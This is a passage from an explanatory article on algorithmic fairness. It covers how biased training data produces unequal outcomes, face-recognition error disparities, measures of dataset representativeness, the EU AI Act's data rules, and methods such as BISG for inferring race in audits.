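# Algorithmic Fairness in Machine Learning: Auditing Training Data and Preventing the Amplification of Inequality

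## How data produces unequal outcomes

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated systems treat different groups of people, and how to find and correct treatment that is unjustifiably worse for some of them. It mostly concerns machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for a decision from past cases. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, hospitals to allocate care, and police forces to search for faces. Race, sex, age and disability have long affected who gets hired, treated or arrested, so a system that closely fits past cases can repeat the pattern. Law and ethics restrict unequal treatment based on these characteristics, called protected attributes. An audit is a structured check for unequal treatment, and much of it involves examining the data.

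### A hiring model in numbers

A hypothetical employer wants a model to help it choose whom to interview. The training data are records of several thousand people it has hired. Each record contains features, such as years of experience and a test result, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model should learn to predict. Here the label is whether a manager rated the person's first year as good. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. The model then gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the employer interviews applicants who score above a threshold it has chosen, such as 0.6.

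Before relying on the model, the employer tests it on 200 past employees, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, whose records were not used in training. Each employee falls into one of four cells.

| | Good rating | Poor rating |
|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | True positives: A 40, B 18 | False positives: A 10, B 7 |
| Score below threshold | False negatives: A 10, B 12 | True negatives: A 40, B 63 |

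Four rates follow from these counts (TP, FP, FN and TN stand for the cells).

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share whose label is positive | (TP + FN) / everyone | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate: share who get the favourable decision | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate: share of true negatives wrongly selected | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 10% |
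| False negative rate: share of true positives missed | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 40% |

A good worker from group B is twice as likely to miss an interview as a good worker from group A, even though the model is right about 80 people in group A and 81 in group B. A report of accuracy alone would hide this difference. Group B's selection rate is half of group A's, an impact ratio of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would reduce false negatives in both groups but increase false positives. Which error is more harmful depends on how the model is used. In hiring, a false negative denies a capable person a chance, while in a police search a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

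All 200 people in the table passed the employer's old selection process, so the table has no data on applicants the employer rejected. The label "good worker" is also only a manager's opinion.

### Where inequality enters

The employer can find a gap like the one above without knowing how to close it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more photos of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable for a job. He also collects more records of women, but the results don't change because the labels come from human raters who underrated women. The term "biased data" describes both problems but doesn't show that they need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag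 therefore distinguish six points at which harm can enter.

| Point of entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe an unequal world accurately | In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies; an image search for "CEO" that matches this figure repeats the stereotype |
| Representation bias | The sample holds too few people of some kind | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India; a model trained on it was worse at recognising bridegrooms in photos from India |
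| Measurement bias | A feature or label measures its target less well for some groups | Arrests stand in for crime, but police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups in which the same feature means different things | HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will meet | Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% and 7.4% of two common sets of test faces, so failures on them hardly moved the results |
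| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

Some notation helps explain why the second engineer failed. Let X and Y be the true features and outcomes of a population. A sampling step, s, selects who enters the dataset, and two measurement steps, r and t, turn X and Y into the recorded features and labels. Collecting more records changes s but not r or t. If the fault lies in t, as with the job ratings, a larger sample reproduces it more precisely. This fault is called label bias, which means that the label measures what it stands for better in some groups than in others.

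Representation bias can occur even with perfect random sampling. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 people contains about 50 of its members, and the model's predictions for them will be less reliable than for everyone else. Aggregation bias arises when the relation between features and outcome differs between two groups, so that a single simple formula may fit neither, even if the data contains equal numbers of each.

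*Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes a later version of this list that adds learning bias, in which choices made in building the model widen gaps in performance. A related problem is bias amplification, where the model's predictions tie group to outcome more strongly than the training data do. US federal agencies include opacity in their own list in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), because a developer who cannot see how a system works may not know whether it is fair. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) catalogue 30 types of bias and include generative systems, which produce text and images. They also argue that bias has meaning only relative to some goal or standard. This is clearest for historical bias. For example, checking the data cannot settle what share of women an image search for "CEO" should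 show, so someone has to decide, and an auditor should record who did and why.

### Lost opportunities and demeaning portrayals

The hiring model and the image search also differ in the harm they do. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds a good, such as a job, a loan or medical care, from members of a group. It causes representational harm when it demeans a group or fails to represent it. One case from 2013 involves both. A search engine showed advertisements about criminal records more often when users searched for African American names. Suresh and Guttag point out that the harm would be allocative if a lender refused a loan after seeing the advertisement, and that the advertisement would still have spread the stereotype if nobody acted on it.

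Selection rates and error rates describe decisions, so they suit audits of allocative harm. They don't measure whether a picture is demeaning, so audits of text and images need other measures.

### From disparate impact to *Gender Shades*

In the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers debated what would make a test or selection rule fair to different groups. The debate had largely died out by the end of the 1970s, but it revived around 2016. That year, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, examined the steps of data mining in light of American anti-discrimination law. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that is neutral on its face can still be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group much more than others and its user cannot justify it. The doctrine fits machine learning well because a model can select one group at a lower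 rate without anyone intending it to. Also in 2016, critics of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, disputed its fairness with its vendor, and the two sides relied on different measures of fairness.

The field's best-known measurements come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess from a photo whether a face is male or female. Between 80% and 86% of the people in existing test sets had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for their range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face a type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They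 ran the programs in April and May 2017.

| Share misclassified | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but at least 61% of each program's errors. Grouping the results only by sex or only by skin type would have understated how badly the programs did on these women. Face++, for example, did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, which raised its average for darker-skinned people as a whole.

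Poorer image quality in the African portraits is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South African photos, which were sharp, consistent in pose and lighting, and varied in skin type. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in these photos and made no errors on anyone else, though only about 27 of the photos showed lighter women, which limits the comparison. The cause of the gap is less certain, because none of the companies disclosed its training data and because, as Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge, skin colour may itself be a stand-in for face shapes or styles of dress and hair that the training photos lacked.

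All three companies released new versions. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of them.

### What face-recognition tests show now

Face recognition identifies a person, which is a different task from guessing their sex. A recognition system scores the similarity of two photos and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. It can wrongly match photos of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a false non-match). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported in 2019 that most of the algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups.

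Face recognition has become much more accurate since then, but error rates still differ between demographic groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a NIST presentation from June, reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy. It also shows that one algorithm, using a single worldwide threshold, falsely matched pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, once in 3,700 when both were born in India and once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leaders in accuracy changed in NIST's September results but demographic disparities persisted.

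False non-matches and false matches have different causes. False non-matches depend heavily on the photo, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains, and a camera that under-exposes dark skin will raise them. False matches differ between groups even in excellent photos, because an algorithm can give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs from one group. Too few training images of that group can produce this effect.

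Even if the false match rate for one comparison is small, the chance of a false match rises quickly as police search more records. If f is the false match rate for one comparison, the chance of at least one false match among N independent comparisons is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With 1,000 people of the same sex, age band and birthplace in the database, the Polish rate gives a chance of about 4% and the Ghanaian rate about 48%. Some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST measures searches directly.

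The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested the Cognitec facial recognition algorithm that police already use to search the Police National Database. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the false positive rate at a lower threshold setting was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias. That is weaker than a finding of equal error rates, because a test with few errors to count can miss a real difference.

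Setting a threshold is also a policy choice. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

The government's defence was that trained staff checked each match, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine those safeguards. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a second-hand account of a Guardian story, they found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was a lead, not evidence. Deployment bias therefore added to the problem of unequal error rates. In the United States, the Federation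 of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

### The order of an audit

An auditor first decides whom the data should represent and finds out which groups people belong to. The auditor then checks what the labels measure and looks for features that reveal a protected attribute or predict the label only by accident, using separate methods for text and images from the web. The next steps are to decide how much data to collect from each group, measure whether training amplifies bias, choose a fairness criterion and test outcomes against it, including for small and overlapping groups. The data or the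 model is then corrected, and the system is monitored for as long as it is in use.

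## Deciding whom the data should represent

The employer in the hiring example trained its model on people it had already hired, but it will use the model on applicants. An audit therefore starts by naming the reference population, the people on whom the organisation will use the system. The auditor needs to know who they are before checking whether the data represent them. "Representative" has several meanings, and a dataset can meet one without meeting another.

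### Four meanings of "representative"

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) traced the word "representativeness" through more than a century of use and found no single definition. Four of its meanings matter for training data. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of a population, and a developer can afford 1,000 records.

| Meaning | What the 1,000 records contain | Purpose it suits | Weakness |
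|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature: each group has its population share | 600, 300 and 100 | Estimating averages for the whole population | The smallest group may have too few records |
| Coverage: every relevant kind of person appears, in any proportion | For example 450, 300 and 250 | Systems that will meet unfamiliar populations | Raw averages no longer describe the population |
| Equal group sizes | About 333 each | Comparing error rates between groups | A varied group may need more records than a uniform one |
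| Enough cases for reliable performance in each group | Whatever number each group needs | Systems that must work for everyone they are used on | Nobody knows the number before testing |

Of the meanings of "representative", a miniature of the population has the longest history in statistics. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute as a substitute for counting everyone, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. His approach allows people to have unequal chances of selection, as long as the statistician knows those chances and weights the answers to match. A developer can therefore include extra people from a small group and still estimate figures for the whole population.

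Raji and Buolamwini introduced equal group sizes to the fairness literature, coining the term "user-representative sets" for datasets with the same number of people from each subgroup of users. As Chasalow and Levy note, this may mean including extra people from smaller groups, which avoids the shortage of records that a proportionate sample can leave. Calculating how many records each group should get from a fixed budget is a separate problem.

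Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, reduce the many meanings of "representative" to three that an auditor can measure. A sample can be a *reflection* of the population, which corresponds to the miniature; it can give *coverage* of the population's variety; or it can consist of *representatives*, typical cases that each stand for a group. Typical cases help summarise data, but they leave out the variation within a group that a model needs to learn.

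### Reflection and coverage in census data

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared reflection with coverage using US census records of 195,665 people in California. They trained models to predict the logarithm of a person's income from age, sex, race, education, working hours and a few other features. They trained one model on a miniature, a random sample of about 31,000 people that kept the state's proportions across 54 combinations of age band, sex and race. They trained another on a coverage sample of the same size, which favoured people with few close neighbours in the data.

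The miniature had a lower average squared error than the coverage model on Californians held back from training, 0.79 against 0.83. Outside California, the coverage model did better in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. Training on Massachusetts instead of California produced the same pattern.

The coverage sample also narrowed the gap between predictions for White people, who made up 62.2% of the Californian data, and for Native Americans, who made up 0.9%. The gap fell from 0.24 to 0.16 on a scale where 0 means that a person's group makes no difference to the spread of predictions. This doesn't prove that the model served Native Americans better, because the scale compares predictions and doesn't measure errors. A second measure, which takes actual incomes into account, fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010, but it was already tiny.

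A miniature therefore suits a system that will be used on the population it was trained on and whose users care most about average error. Coverage is safer for a system that will be used on other populations, but it helps a minority only if the sampling method can distinguish the minority's members from everyone else. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite earlier work on summarizing image collections, in which choosing visually varied pictures did not reliably balance the sexes because the algorithm could rate pictures of men and women as very similar.

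### Setting up the comparison

The auditor begins by writing down what the system will decide, about whom, where and for how long. An employer that recruits in one city gains nothing from matching its data to national figures. Its applicants are the obvious reference population, but if past treatment has discouraged members of group B from applying, a dataset that matches the applicants will also have too few of them. The employer can check for this by also comparing the dataset with everyone in the area who has the right qualifications. A hospital faces a similar choice, since its current patients do not include people who cannot reach it.

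Developers often sample a narrower population than the one they say their data represents. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a 2020 review of US studies that trained clinical algorithms. It found that 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that 34 states supplied no patients.

Ideals can also influence whom researchers count. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a town "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", yet they looked for one with few Black and foreign-born residents and left Black residents out of their results. When they asked schoolchildren whether the white race was the best on earth, they excluded Black pupils' answers. Many readers still took the book as a description of the nation.

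A further difficulty is that a model learns from data about past people but makes decisions about future ones. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged African Americans the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with census figures that showed higher mortality. Activists replied that death rates from the era of slavery need not persist, and that equal treatment was a right even if they did. Newer data could test only the claim about death rates, because the claim to equal treatment was a moral one.

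After defining the population, the auditor chooses which attributes to compare. No list is complete, and as Maghool and Ceravolo note, the choice of subgroups determines which differences are visible. An attribute is worth including if it probably affects the outcome or the system's accuracy, or if it matters socially or legally.

Checking each attribute separately can miss groups that are absent from the data. For example, a population might be one quarter each men from group A, women from group A, men from group B and women from group B. A dataset that is half men from A and half women from B would match this population exactly on sex and on group, yet contain no women from A and no men from B. Auditors can catch such gaps by comparing combinations of attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, three age bands and nine racial categories make 54 combinations, and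 adding the 50 US states makes 2,700, many of them almost empty. For this reason, researchers who tried to balance the people in ImageNet could do so for only one attribute at a time. An auditor should therefore choose a few combinations in advance, starting with those where earlier evidence points to harm.

The last preparation is to find benchmark figures for the reference population. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is made up. A census can supply figures for residents, and an employer's own records can supply them for applicants. The auditor should note the date of the figures and check that they use the same categories as the dataset, because a benchmark that merges several ethnic groups into "other" cannot reveal that one of them is missing from the data.

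### Measuring the gap

Total variation distance is a simple way to compare two sets of shares. If p is a group's share of the dataset and q is its share of the reference population, then

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|,

where Σ means adding up over all groups. The distance is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the dataset and the population have no group in common. It equals the proportion of the dataset that would have to move from one group to another to produce a match.

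Take the population from the table above and a dataset with shares of 80%, 17% and 3%.

| Group | Population share | Dataset share | Absolute difference | Dataset share ÷ population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle | 30% | 17% | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Smallest | 10% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The differences add up to 0.40, so the distance is 0.20. In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield and Konya (2026) subtract the distance from 1 so that higher scores are better. The example scores 0.80, on the border between the bands they label "good" and "excellent". They designed the index for surveys and also propose it for auditing machine-learning datasets.

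That label would mislead anyone concerned about the smallest group, which has only 30% of its due share. This shortfall appears in the last column of the table but not in the distance, because a small group can contribute little to the total. A dataset with shares of 66%, 34% and 0% contains nobody from the smallest group, yet its distance is only 0.10 and its score of 0.90 is labeled "excellent". An audit should therefore report the ratio for every group next to the overall distance, along with the number of records. For this group, a ratio of 0.30 means 300 people in a dataset of 10,000 but only 3 in a dataset of 100.

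Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting a second number, the design effect, because their index treats a surplus and a shortage of the same size alike. An analyst can correct a population average by giving each record a weight of q/p, so that each person from the smallest group in the example counts as 3.3 people. Heavy reliance on a few records makes the average less precise. The design effect measures the loss:

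design effect = Σ q²/p.

The design effect in the example is 1.31, so 10,000 records give an average about as precise as 7,600 records whose group shares match the population's. Reversing every difference gives shares of 40%, 43% and 17%. The distance is still 0.20, but the design effect falls to 1.17, and the 10,000 records are equivalent to about 8,600. Weighting can't restore a group that has no records. The design effect describes estimates for the whole population, so an auditor can't use it to judge how well a model will work for the smallest group.

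Scores also depend on how finely the auditor divides the population. Hadfield and Konya applied their index to Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 respondents in each of seven rounds. The survey averaged 0.99 on gender and 0.83 on continent, but 0.34 on combinations of country, gender and age. Sample size explains part of the drop, because even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 people could score only 0.79 across the 2,699 combinations.

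More data does not solve this by itself. The World Values Survey had about 57,600 respondents per round but scored only 0.20 on the same combinations, because it covered fewer countries. It was still far more informative about the people it covered, with an effective sample of about 5,700, compared with 189 for Global Dialogues.

### Missing and poor-quality records

A group can have its full share of records and still be poorly represented if those records are incomplete. Suppose the example dataset holds 10,000 people and a test result is missing for 5% of the largest group, 10% of the middle group and 40% of the smallest. Many developers delete incomplete records. Doing so here leaves 7,600, 1,530 and 180 people in the three groups. The overall distance rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, but the smallest group falls from 30% of its due share to 19%.

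The auditor should count the missing values for each feature in each group, compare the groups, and repeat the comparison on the records the developer actually used. The reason values are missing also matters. If doctors seldom ordered a blood test for some patients, filling in the missing results with an average hides a difference in care. The auditor should also compare data quality across groups, including how old the records are, how often two sources disagree about the same person, and how sharp and well lit any photographs are.

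### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will set legal requirements for the data used in systems it classes as high-risk, which include tools for screening job applicants. *Article 10*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the groups on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. A provider can combine several datasets to meet these standards.

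The article also requires providers to consider, when managing their data, where the data came from, what they assume the data measure, how they cleaned and labelled them, and which gaps remain. They must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against those biases. A separate article governs when they may use sensitive personal data to do this. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 10 omits "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", so an auditor should work from the numbered paragraphs.

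Article 10 sets no threshold or formula, so a distance of 0.20 is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself. Because the test depends on the intended purpose, a provider could plausibly defend a deliberately balanced dataset as well as a miniature of the population. The wording about groups makes it harder to defend a dataset by its overall score alone. A planned European standard, prEN 18284, may add more detail, as it is meant to define metrics for representativeness and other qualities of datasets. Work on it began in September 2024, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

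These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them, citing slow progress on standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| High-risk system | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
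| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for Annex III systems. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 10 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

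Article 13 of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), will require the instructions for a high-risk system to include, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training data. An employer could compare those details with its own applicants before buying a tool.

### Datasheets and STANDING Together

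Auditors often examine data long after someone else collected it, so they depend on what that person wrote down. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes questions for a dataset's creators to answer when they release it. The answers cover why they created the dataset, whether it is a sample from a larger set, and how they drew the sample. Creators must also say whether the sample is representative and explain either how they verified this or why it is not.

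Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest more specific entries. Creators should name the target population and say whether they aimed for reflection, coverage or representatives. They should describe the sampling in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, then report a measure that fits their aim. Total variation distance would suit reflection. Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, is one option for coverage. It is highest when all groups are the same size. With natural logarithms, it is 1.10 for three equal groups, 0.90 for the 60/30/10 miniature and 0.58 for the 80/17/3 dataset.

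The STANDING Together recommendations apply the same idea to health data. An international group published them in December 2024 with input from more than 350 people from 58 countries. The 29 recommendations are in two parts. One part covers what people who compile health datasets should document, including which groups are missing and how they assigned people to categories. Under the other, people who use the datasets to build or test systems should identify the groups at risk of worse results and evaluate performance for each. Both datasheets and the STANDING Together recommendations are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them.

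Dataset creators seem to describe their procedures more reliably than they justify their claims. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference required documentation and recommended formats such as datasheets. All 108 papers described their sampling in some way, but ten claimed without giving grounds that their data were representative. One datasheet called its data "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" because they came from long Wikipedia passages. At ICCV, a computer-vision conference, 2 of 32 dataset papers from the same year made unsupported claims. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard classified the papers' claims but did not check whether they were true. They also studied published research data, so their survey cannot show how companies document the private datasets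 behind their products.

### Counting people and consulting them

The methods above measure who is in the data, but critics object that being in a dataset gives a person no control over what an organisation collects or what it does with the results. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with the history of American crop statistics. From the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers, chosen for their good judgement, to report on the harvests around them. When these reports proved inaccurate, the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms, and it eventually adopted random sampling. The volunteers had not been typical farmers, but they had a lasting relationship with the department. Farmers in a random sample could do little except refuse to answer, and the figures increasingly served government planning instead of the farmers.

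The objection to collecting more data about underrepresented groups is strongest when the system itself may do harm. A company with too few dark-skinned faces in its data can photograph more dark-skinned people, but the intrusion may fall mostly on those least able to refuse. Better data could reduce false matches in police face searches, but it would not settle whether the police should run those searches. Some campaigners have therefore asked for their communities to be left out of datasets altogether.

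Leaving people out of the data can also harm them. Without records of a group, nobody can measure whether a system treats it worse, and powerful institutions sometimes prefer not to collect figures that would embarrass them. Chasalow and Levy cite the missing statistics on police brutality in the United States. The objection is therefore a strong argument against letting the developer alone decide whom to count and why, but only a weak one against counting in general.

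Consultation raises the question of representation again, because someone has to choose whom to consult. A panel that mirrors the population may contain only one or two members of the group most at risk, and the others can easily outvote them. Lawyers and advocates from outside the group may know more about its rights but misjudge what its members want. An organisation can also hold meetings to make a finished decision look legitimate. An auditor can test for this by asking when the consultation took place, what participants were free to change (including whether to collect the data at all), and what the organisation changed as a result.

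## Finding out which groups people belong to

An auditor can't compare the selection rates of groups A and B without knowing who belongs to each, and many organisations don't record this. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race, yet the law generally stops them from asking applicants their race. An auditor without such records has four ways to get the missing information.

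| Method | Cost | Main errors | Who is most often missing or misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people | A question for everyone, and a sensitive record to protect | Refusals, and answers that change over time | People who decline to answer or whom no category fits |
| Link to other records | Legal access and a shared identifier | Guessed entries and outdated categories | Small, mixed and "other" ethnic groups |
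| Infer from name and address | Very little per person | Errors that vary with wealth, neighbourhood and marriage | Black people in wealthy areas, Asian and Hispanic women |
| Label faces or text | Annotators' time for a sample, then little for the rest | Labels describe how someone appears to others | Nonbinary people, and people near the border between two categories |

### Asking people or looking them up

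Self-report is the usual standard for ethnicity. ADR UK's *Who gets to define ethnicity?* argues that people know their own identity better, and have more authority over it, than anyone else who assigns them a category. People's answers still change, however. Simpson, Jivraj and Warren (2016), in *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011*, compared the same people's census records over time and found that instability had doubled since the previous decade.

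Some people also decline to answer. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2021) combined several administrative sources and found that 5.0% of people had refused to state their ethnicity at the latest request. Refusals distort an audit if they are related to the outcome. In the hiring example, the model selects 25 of 100 people from group B. Suppose the employer asks about group membership only after its decisions, and 40 of the 75 rejected people leave the question blank. Group B's selection rate then appears to be 25 of 60, or 42%, instead of 25%. Asking everyone before the decision, and keeping the answers away from whoever makes it, reduces this risk.

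Linking to older records avoids asking people a new question, but the quality of those records varies by group. In *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*, Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025) linked four English health datasets to people's answers in the 2021 census. Agreement was at least 96% for White British people and 93% for Bangladeshi people in every dataset. It was at most 75% for mixed groups, 19% for "Other Black" and 6% for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. Staff sometimes enter their own assumption about a patient's ethnicity, and later records can repeat it. The hospital data still use categories from 2001, which have no code for Arabs or for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. About a fifth of the people in the hospital data have no stated or known ethnicity. An audit could use these records to compare White British and Bangladeshi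 patients, but not to learn how a system treats Gypsies and Irish Travellers.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

Auditors who can neither ask nor link often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. It combines two census figures: how common a surname is within each group, and the share of each group in the person's neighbourhood. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes the calculation, which for a person with surname s living in place g is

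P(race r | s, g) = P(s | r) × P(r | g) / Σ [P(s | r′) × P(r′ | g)],

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′.

Take a loan applicant called Marlow. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | White | Black | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People called Marlow per 10,000 in the group | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Group's share of the neighbourhood | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Product | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Product ÷ total of 2.7 | 52% | 44% | 4% |

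The name is three times as common among Black people, but the neighbourhood's racial makeup outweighs this, so an analyst who picks the most likely group will record Marlow as White. If Marlow moved to an area that was 30% White, 60% Black and 10% other, the same formula would give an 84% probability of being Black.

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that this assumption is less likely to hold for broad categories. The US census puts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Vietnamese origin into one "Asian" group, although they have different surnames and tend to live in different places.

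Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, tested BISG on Florida voters, who state their race when they register. It misclassified 15.1% of them overall. The error rate was 6.7% for White voters, 15.1% for Hispanic voters, 33.5% for Black voters, 47.5% for Asian voters and 99.7% for those in the "Other" category. Among Black voters in the wealthiest neighbourhoods it was close to 100%, for the reason the Marlow example illustrates. This complicates lending audits, because the Black applicants with the best chance of a loan are the ones BISG is most likely to count as White.

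Surname-based methods can also misclassify women who change their names when they marry. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, tested a version of BISG that also uses first names on voter files from six states. The method correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Many of the misclassified women had taken the surname of a husband of another race, and excluding such women roughly halved the gap between Asian men and women. In North Carolina, using old voter files to classify some of these women by their earlier surnames raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for Hispanic women and from 13.5% to 40.1% for Asian women.

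Language models can use a whole name at once. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reports accuracy of up to 84.7% on samples balanced by race, against 68.2% for BISG. Accuracy figures can overstate a model's performance if it declines to label difficult names. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave two hosted models from 2025 about 40,000 names each, for about $28 in fees. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the North Carolina voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. An older tool trained on voter files correctly labelled 90.0% of the same people. Haiku's missing labels fell disproportionately on older Black voters, and estimates based on its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years.

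### How guessed labels change the measured gap

An error in one person's label matters less to an audit than its effect on the difference between groups. US regulators once used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car loan company. The case was controversial, partly because studies suggested that the method exaggerated disparities. Chen and colleagues worked out why this happens and when the method can understate disparities instead.

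Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The high-income one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income one has the reverse. A *thresholded* estimate assigns each person to their most likely group, so everyone in the high-income area counts as A and everyone in the low-income area as B. A *weighted* estimate counts each person in the high-income area as 0.7 A and 0.3 B. The first two lending policies below come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is an added illustration.

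| Lending policy | True gap (A minus B) | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the high-income area and nobody in the other | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| High-income area: approve 70% of A and 80% of B. Low-income area: 20% of A and 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Approve 80% of A and 40% of B in both areas | 40 | 16 | 6 |

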